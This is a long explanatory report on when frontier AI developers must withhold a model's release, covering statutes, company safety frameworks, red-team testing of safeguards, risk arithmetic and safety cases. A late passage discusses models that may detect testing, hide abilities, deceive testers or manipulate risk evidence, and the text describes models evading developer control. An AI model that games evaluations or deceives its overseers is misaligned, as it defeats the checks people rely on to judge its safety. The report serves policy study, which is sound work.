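# When developers of frontier AI models must withhold release, and how governments could block one

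## What a deployment gate decides, and the terms it uses

A deployment gate is a rule that stops a developer from releasing an AI model while the risk that remains after safeguards is above a stated level. The release decision comes late in development, when the developer has a trained model, test results on what the model can do, and a set of planned safeguards. The developer can release the model to the general public, restrict it to a smaller group such as a few dozen vetted customers, delay release while its engineers strengthen the safeguards, or withhold the model altogether. When the remaining risk is too high, a gate rules out public release and sometimes restricted release as well.

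Companies have written deployment gates into their own policies, governments have asked for them, and legislatures have argued over them. The vocabulary has shifted in the process, so a word like "deploy" can have a narrower meaning in a statute than in a company's policy.

### Which models, and what counts as release

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legislators need a test that a company can apply before it knows how capable its model will be, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training. California Legislature's *Senate Bil No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, according to an analysis on the AI Act website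 of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk under the European law but fall outside the Californian one. These thresholds determine which models a law covers, and whether a particular model is safe enough to release is a separate, later question because the number of operations doesn't measure danger.

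Under the California statute, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A company can therefore give an unreleased model to an *independent evaluator*, an outside body that tests it, without legally deploying it.

*Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is publicly released. For example, engineers might let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's servers. A model can escape its developer's control from those servers even if no customer has used it. The California law partly addresses this risk by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to describe how they review their safeguards both before deploying a frontier model and before using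 it extensively in-house.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Publishing them for download, known as releasing *open weights*, also raises the stakes of the decision, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. A company that sells access through its own servers can later tighten a filter or cut off a user, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. In its response to a US government consultation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) concluded that releasing the weights of future systems is appropriate only if one can be confident that it will not cause significant harm.

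### Risk before and after safeguards

Suppose tests show that a new model, with no protections around it, can guide a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen. The model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a specified ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology similarly covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine that set capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold requires the developer to strengthen its safeguards before release, but does not in itself forbid release.

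*Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk. The developer can train the model to refuse such questions, filter users' questions and the model's answers, limit detailed biology to verified laboratories, and protect the weights against theft. Testers then spend a few weeks trying to get the dangerous help anyway, and some of them succeed. *Residual risk* is the danger that remains with all the safeguards in place. Two equally capable models will have crossed the same capability threshold, but if one has much better filters, its residual risk is lower, and a gate could let that model through and stop the other.

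The *acceptance criterion* is the stated maximum residual risk at which the developer may release a model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give a template for a precise criterion, under which a model may add at most Y percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals use AI to do X dollars' worth of damage. They call this a risk threshold and consider it more principled than a capability threshold because it limits risk directly.

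Company policies mostly use words where this template has X and Y. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's aims to keep residual risk at "acceptable levels", according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. These phrases set a limit without saying where it is, so whoever makes the decision has to judge that. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, at least separates the steps. A signatory specifies its acceptance criteria, determines whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and on that basis decides whether to proceed with development, sale or use.

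All of this depends on an honest risk estimate, and the company making it usually wants to release the model. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It therefore calls for thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

### How large a harm the law has in mind

Most of the state debate in the US concerns *catastrophic risk*. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human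 oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

The definition would cover a model that helps a small group make a nerve agent, if the attack that followed badly injured 60 people. If a model helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal modest sums, the harm would fall outside the definition even if losses totaled several billion dollars, because no single incident would reach the figure.

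The definition also has an exclusion for information that the public can already find in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". An answer can therefore fall outside the definition because it is in a textbook, but not because a rival company's chatbot also gives it. This limit is relevant to arguments about *marginal risk*, the risk that one model adds to what other available models already pose.

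The figures have changed over time and differ between jurisdictions. An earlier version of New York's bill defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. The European approach is broader and also covers infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

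The phrase "more than 50 people" in the California definition describes the size of a harm, so it isn't an acceptance criterion. An acceptance criterion has to specify how probable such a harm may be before the developer must hold the model back, and the definition's only words on probability are "foreseeable and material". A gate might reasonably treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths differently from a one-in-a-million chance, but the definition alone doesn't specify how.

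### Four rules that sound alike

People who say the law should stop companies from releasing dangerous models may mean any of four rules. The rules differ in who decides and in when anyone outside the company gets a say.

| Rule | Who decides on release | When outsiders can act |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your own published framework | The developer, by limits it wrote itself | Usually after release, if the developer broke its own framework |
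| Do not release above this level of risk | The developer first, by a limit that lawmakers or a regulator set; an agency or court may overrule it | Before or after release |
| Do not release without permission | A public authority | Before release |
| Release, but pay if harm follows | The developer; a court later decides who pays | After the harm |

Take the pathogen example again, and suppose that testers got past the safeguards in 8 of 100 attempts.

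Under the first rule, whether a release complies depends on the company's *safety framework*, its published document on how it assesses severe risks and decides on release. If the framework tolerates 10 successes in 100, the release complies, but if it tolerates only 5, the release is a violation even if nobody is hurt. If the framework says only that risks must be "adequately mitigated", an enforcer will struggle to show a violation. California's law is an example of the first rule. It requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and Gluck puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

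Under the second rule, the law sets the limit instead of the company. If a statute allowed no more than 5 successes in 100, every developer would face that limit and could not loosen it by rewriting its own framework. A real statute would more likely use a phrase such as "unreasonable risk", and the dispute would then be over what that phrase means. MIRI's standard for open weights is a proposal of this type. The developer still makes the first assessment, though, so a company that counts 4 successes where a more determined tester would find 8 can release in good faith, and the error comes to light only if someone else runs the tests.

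Under a licensing rule, a developer can't release a model until the regulator approves it, whereas under a risk limit, a developer that believes it is within the limit may release without waiting for a response. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS. The idea came back briefly in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order under which future models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release.

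The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Under these agreements, officials may learn what a model can do before the public does, but the company still decides whether to release it. New York's rule is closer in form to a permission requirement, since Gluck reports that a large developer may not deploy a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, so it is a registration that a developer could complete even if its model were dangerous.

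The fourth rule contains no gate. The developer may release a model at any level of risk, and the prospect of paying for the damage is supposed to make it careful. California's penalty instead applies to breaches of the law's duties, such as failing to follow the published framework, whether or not anyone was harmed.

A legislature can combine these rules, and a government can also act outside them. A *blocking order* is a binding decision by an agency or court that stops, restricts or reverses a model's release. It may enforce a risk limit or a permission requirement, or it may rest on a law written for other purposes. The export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, rested on such a law.

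### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The gate began as a voluntary practice. METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea then sought a common version, and on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, they announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

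The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes the central promise that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if their safeguards fail to keep risks below the thresholds they have set. In AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the same promise follows a more ordinary duty for each signatory to set out processes to develop and deploy its models further only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below the thresholds.

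In practice, that works more like the first rule, though it sounds like the second, a ban on release above a level of risk. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its model stays below them. Companies may change their approaches as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly, and the text sets no penalty for a breach. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's announcement and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

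The wording also conflates two of the terms above. Under the commitments, a threshold may consist of a capability, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. If a company picks a capability, such as the ability to guide a novice in obtaining a pathogen, a filter on the model's answers makes that ability harder to reach but does not remove it. "Residual risk below the threshold" therefore has no clear meaning for that company until it adds an acceptance criterion.

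The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so, leaving eight of the twenty signatories without a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, contained conditions for halting deployment, the core of what the companies had promised at Seoul. Even where the conditions exist, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide or to determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54% on that assessment, three times the median.

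At the same summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigations, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Shared thresholds would have given the companies' promise a common limit in place of the limits the commitments let each company choose.

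## How remaining risk is estimated and compared with a limit

A limit on residual risk is only useful if someone can estimate a model's risk and compare it with the limit. The estimate starts with a description of how harm could occur, draws on tests of the model and its safeguards, and is expressed as a probability or an expected amount of damage per year. Some inputs come from tests that a developer can repeat, but others are guesses by a handful of experts.

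### From a threat scenario to an estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole sequence for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

The developer begins with a threat scenario narrow enough to test. One example is a lone novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to make a known pathogen; "misuse of biology" would be too broad. Experts on the threat then estimate how many such attempts happen each year, how long people keep trying, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without AI.

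In the next step, a capability test, testers use a version of the model that answers every request to estimate how much the model would raise a novice's chance of success. Combining this estimate with the experts' figures gives the added harm before safeguards.

To test the safeguards, the developer hires a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They work through a set of harmful requests that covers the route to the pathogen, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how many hours it takes. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the developer increases that tester's time by the hours a separate team needed to get round a ban.

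The developer then converts those hours into risk. Clymer and colleagues write the expected damage per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower the risk by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice needs 20 days to put 100 requests to an unprotected model, and getting round the filters takes another 60 days. The novice now needs 80 days to reach the chance of success that the unprotected model would have given after 20, and many will have given up by then.

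Finally, the developer subtracts the risk without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant. If the difference is above the limit, the developer doesn't release the assistant.

Testing continues after release, because far more people will then be looking for ways around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues allow their developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access once the risk estimate starts rising towards the limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a method for getting the model to answer any request became public, so one month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that a user could cause within days.

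### A worked example

A simpler model shows how the pieces interact. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe. Without safeguards, the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. Safeguards remove a share s of that increase. The added chance of a catastrophe in a year is then about

100 × 0.001 × (1 − s) = 0.1 × (1 − s)

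Adding the chances like this slightly overstates the total, but the error is negligible when each chance is so small. In this example, the limit is 0.2% a year.

| Share of the increase that safeguards remove (s) | Added chance of a catastrophe per year | Decision under a 0.2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 10% | Withhold |
| 90% | 1% | Withhold |
| 98% | 0.2% | Release, with nothing to spare |
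| 99% | 0.1% | Release |

Safeguards that remove 90% of the risk (s = 0.9) still leave it at five times the limit. Removing 99% instead cuts the remaining risk tenfold, because the share that the safeguards miss falls from 10% to 1%. If the developer releases open weights, s falls towards zero and the estimated risk rises towards 10%.

Now suppose the developer is unsure of its inputs. With s at 99%, the model is well below the limit at 100 attempts a year and exactly at the limit at 200. At 300, the added risk is 0.3% and the developer should withhold the model, even though the model itself is the same. The developer may have no good way of telling 100 attempts from 300, since the people making them don't identify themselves.

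Uncertainty about s can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. Say the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that s is 99%, and a 20% chance that somebody will find a trick that reduces it to 90%. The most likely added risk is 0.1%, which is under the limit, but the average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%, which is over it. Two developers with the same beliefs would therefore make opposite decisions if one reported the most likely figure and the other the average. The average is the better guide here because it weights the bad case by its probability.

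More testing helps, but slowly. Suppose a red team makes 150 independent attempts and one gets through. If the developer uses the share blocked as its estimate of s, it gets 99.3%, for an added risk of about 0.07%. But at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is also consistent with a true leak rate as high as 3.1%, which would put the risk at 0.31%. Even if all 150 attempts had failed, the developer could only have ruled out leak rates above about 2%, which is the rate the limit allows.

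A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the estimate and the limit. With a margin of a factor of four, the developer would release only if the estimate were 0.05% or lower, which requires s of at least 99.5%. The developer would then have to delay releasing the model with one leak in 150 attempts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, scales the margin to the uncertainty, and Koessler and colleagues add that the margin should be larger for more serious and irreversible harms.

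A margin sometimes holds back a model that was safe. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A margin is also too small if the estimate is wrong by more than the margin. If there were really 1,000 attempts a year, a factor of four would not be enough.

### Safety cases

A release decision depends on many claims like these, which readers can't see in a single number. A *safety case* sets them out as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components. In the worked example, the objective is to keep the added risk at or below 0.2%. The arguments are that the safeguards remove at least 98% of the increase and that there are no more than 100 attempts a year. The evidence includes the red team's results and the experts' estimates. The scope is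 access through the company's own servers with the current filters, so the case would no longer hold if the company published the weights.

Clymer and colleagues built a case with more layers. Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above the limit. To support this, the developer must show that novices following one particular route to harm are the only serious concern, that its tests overstate the danger, if anything, that it will correct problems within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Each of these claims rests on others. For instance, the tests overstate the danger only if the red team is better at evading safeguards than real novices are. The developer supports this by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them well for each success, and making sure they own no shares in the company.

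A safety case lets critics challenge specific claims. An outside reviewer who thinks the red team was too weak can point to the claim that relies on its work and trace how much of the conclusion depends on that claim. Developers could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, and regulators could use one to check compliance.

The weakness of this case is that its most basic claims rest on expert judgment. The evidence that the test requests resemble real ones is "expert assessment", and so is the evidence that the risk model's inputs are cautious. The format makes these judgments visible but doesn't make them more accurate. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer could make all of them err on the side of caution.

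*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those of safety-critical industries, notes that designers can never remove every risk. In those industries, a "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work to reduce it. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, adds another method because some harmful answers still get through, and then accepts that the training also makes the model flatter its users more.

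### Why most companies use capability thresholds

A company can find out in weeks whether a model solves a set of hard problems, but not how many terrorists will try to use it. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them.

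For these reasons, they recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought risk estimates should inform release decisions for now but not determine them. They expected risk thresholds to play a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

A capability threshold can be concrete. METR's template includes one that a model meets if it can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A tester can check this without knowing anything about attackers.

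A developer can derive such a threshold from a risk limit by working the example backwards. With 100 attempts a year and no safeguards, the added risk stays within 0.2% as long as the model raises each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.002 percentage points. The developer would look for the level of skill in biology that gives about that much help, and require safeguards above it. If the developer trusts those safeguards to remove 90% of the increase, the model can give ten times as much help, 0.02 points, before stronger safeguards are needed. The threshold still depends on uncertain numbers, but the developer uses them once, in advance, and no longer has to argue about them when a finished model is waiting.

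That last point is an advantage because the company has an interest in releasing the model. But most capability thresholds don't come from a calculation like this. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A threshold can also be too lenient. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that if a company never measures risk, it can't know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Deciding how good the safeguards have to be therefore still requires estimating residual risk.

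### Where the limit could come from

The 0.2% in the example was arbitrary. A real limit needs a justification, and the three main candidates are a fixed figure, a comparison with the risk that other models already pose, and a weighing of risk against benefit.

Aviation and nuclear power use fixed numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

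The best argument for a fixed figure is that it is set before the results come in. A company that estimates a risk of 0.4% can't then choose 0.5% as its limit so that the model passes. The same figure can also apply to both biological and cyber risks, so that developers don't spend heavily on one while neglecting an equal danger from the other.

One reply is that AI developers can't measure risks as small as those other industries regulate. The Dutch nuclear limit for accidents that kill 10 × N people is a probability of 10⁻⁵/N² per year, so it falls with the square of the death toll. For 50 deaths, N is 5 and the limit is 4 in 10 million. To meet it in the worked example, safeguards would have to remove 99.9996% of the increase, and a red team would need about 750,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate that. Other industries also don't agree on a limit that AI developers could adopt.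 In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

A fixed limit also needs a defined scope, such as one model or all models together. If each model may add 0.2% risk a year and ten companies each release one, the total is about 2%. US regulators of rocket launches faced a similar problem. They had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A regulator could divide a total limit among AI developers, but a company acting alone can't.

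One argument for a marginal limit is that a release decision affects only the difference between the world with the model and the world without it. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer pauses to meet an absolute standard while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

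It is hard to decide what to compare the model with. Suppose a rival has already released an equally helpful model with no safeguards. The new model adds almost nothing to a world that contains the rival's, even if s is zero, so it passes any marginal limit. It would add about 10% to a world with neither model. The rival can make the same argument by pointing to the new model, and both unprotected models stay available. Koessler and colleagues warned of this problem in 2024, saying that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

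Risk can also build up gradually when the limit applies to each model separately. Ten successive models that each add 0.1% to the yearly risk would all pass a 0.2% limit, but together they would add 1%.

A company can prevent the drift by fixing the baseline. METR recorded in December 2025 that OpenAI measured its biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, and that Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. But a fixed baseline no longer measures what a release would change today, which was the appeal of the marginal approach. Anthropic instead says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

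A marginal limit should count additional harm rather than the percentage increase in harm. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The argument for weighing benefits is that withholding a model also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a drug it would have helped find. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits should always take benefits into account, so that a more useful activity gets a higher limit. International maritime regulators have tried to do this numerically. They estimated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, using company revenues as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

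Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific advance may never appear in the developer's accounts. The worst case is even harder to value, because the decision depends on a guess about the size of an event that has never happened. In the worked example without safeguards, the added risk is 10% a year. If the catastrophe costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and a popular model could plausibly be worth more than that. If it costs $10 trillion, even safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk leave an expected loss of $10 billion a year.

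It also matters who weighs the benefits against the risks, because the developer collects the revenue, while the people harmed may never have used the model. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit. The objection to companies deciding is especially strong when a company judges for itself that the benefits are large enough.

British safety law combines a fixed limit with a weighing of costs. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. In a band below that limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". For an AI developer, this would mean that a model with a 0.15% risk isn't automatically cleared under a 0.2% limit. If another month of work on its filters would halve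 the risk, the developer would have to do it. The standard gives developers a reason to keep improving after they have met the limit, which a single limit doesn't, though critics call it vague.

### What the evidence can support

Murray and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on these inputs, by modeling nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team first estimated these factors for attackers without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two public tests of hacking skill.

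Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached supplied estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then revised them after discussion with the others. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses, as the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five different experts.

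In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two it fell, which the team attributes partly to the language model giving narrower ranges than the baseline figures had. For the ransomware scenario, estimates of the increase in total risk from human experts and from the language model differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Their probability estimates were fairly close, but they differed on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the human experts also differed most among themselves.

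These same inputs reversed the decision in the worked example. A tenfold disagreement can move an estimate from 0.05%, well below the limit, to 0.5%, well above it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They defend publishing the numbers by arguing that experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

In biology, risk estimates have been weakest at inferring from a model's test scores how much it would help with real laboratory work. Models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory methods, but a novice also needs steady hands and sterile technique. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from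 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

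This result does not prove that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. A trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using the models, the models date from mid-2025, and later ones may be more helpful. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

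The trial narrows one input, and the worked example shows by how much. Suppose that an attempt without AI has a 0.1% chance of success, which is again an invented figure, and that the trial's ratio applies to it. At a ratio of 1.42, the model adds 0.042 percentage points per attempt, and safeguards must remove about 95% of the increase to meet the 0.2% limit. At 2.62, it adds 0.162 points, and safeguards must remove almost 99%. At the bottom of the range, the model makes attackers less successful and needs no safeguards. The largest randomised trial of its kind is therefore compatible with needing anything from no safeguards to ones that remove almost 99% of the increase, even before accounting for uncertainty about the number of attempts.

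All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, which would lead the developer to underestimate the help it can give. It might also refuse more firmly than usual, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. If testers measured s at 99% but it was really 95% in ordinary use, the added risk in the worked example would be 0.5%, not the 0.1% the developer had calculated. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all be wrong in the same direction.

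Clymer and colleagues state this assumption as an explicit claim in their safety case. In May 2025 they defended it by arguing that a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The first reason is specific to misuse by people and gives little reassurance about sabotage by the model itself, since a model that aimed to sabotage its developer's work would have a motive to deceive its testers. The second reason depends on the limits of models at the time. By July 2026, Anthropic was declining to guarantee that it could keep meeting its own recommended standard against sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In its policy, Anthropic also anticipates models doing much of the research behind risk assessments,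 and recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

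## The companies' own rules for withholding a model

Careful people can disagree about whether to release a model even when they have the same uncertain risk estimate, so much depends on who decides and on what the company's rules require when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published rules for withholding a model. Each company judges its own models, and at least three of the five let a competitor's behaviour change what they have to do.

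| Company and version | What triggers the gate | What safeguards must achieve | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No single trigger; Anthropic reports on risk every three to six months, and separately on much more capable models | No fixed level; Anthropic explains whether benefits justify the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group |
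| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" | A safety case that the company finds adequate | A corporate governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Risk reduced to "moderate" | Senior leaders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Results on tests of dangerous questions and honesty | Scores within set limits | The company, with an owner assigned to each risk |

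Since January 2026, California has required large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed some details from their 2025 versions.

Google DeepMind's critical capability levels include the ability to help a group with modest resources cause severe harm with a biological weapon. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, and the company makes the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. But it also reserved a broad exception that may let it depart from its protocols if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

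Meta based its rules on scenarios, such as a low-skilled attacker making a known biological weapon. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a scenario, Meta keeps it inside a small research team until safeguards reduce the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk, so a model that offers only what attackers can get elsewhere doesn't meet it.

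xAI is the only one of the five to have set its acceptance criterion as a number. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. An outsider could check these limits, but they are loose. In the worked example with 100 attempts a year, safeguards that let 5% of the danger through would leave an added risk of 0.5% a year, well over the 0.2% limit used there. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would also pass.

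### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI classes dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as High or Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, while a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's law.

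Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, the same standard applies during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. For example, a model rated Critical in cybersecurity could do damage from OpenAI's own servers, because it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach this level.

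At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision.

When OpenAI published these rules in April 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required it to halt development of any such model until it did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that time, pointed out this gap and argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A team that is 60% sure and a team that is 99% sure could both call a risk "sufficiently minimized".

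In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, its main safety document, most of which dated back to 2023. The designation of Astra two weeks later still relied on the framework's April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and confined models to isolated test environments during research.

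The April 2025 version had replaced a rule that sounded stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. That score was for risk after safeguards, so the old rule was closer to a limit on residual risk, while the new one combines a capability threshold with a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the change as strengthening the requirements for what it means to minimize a risk.

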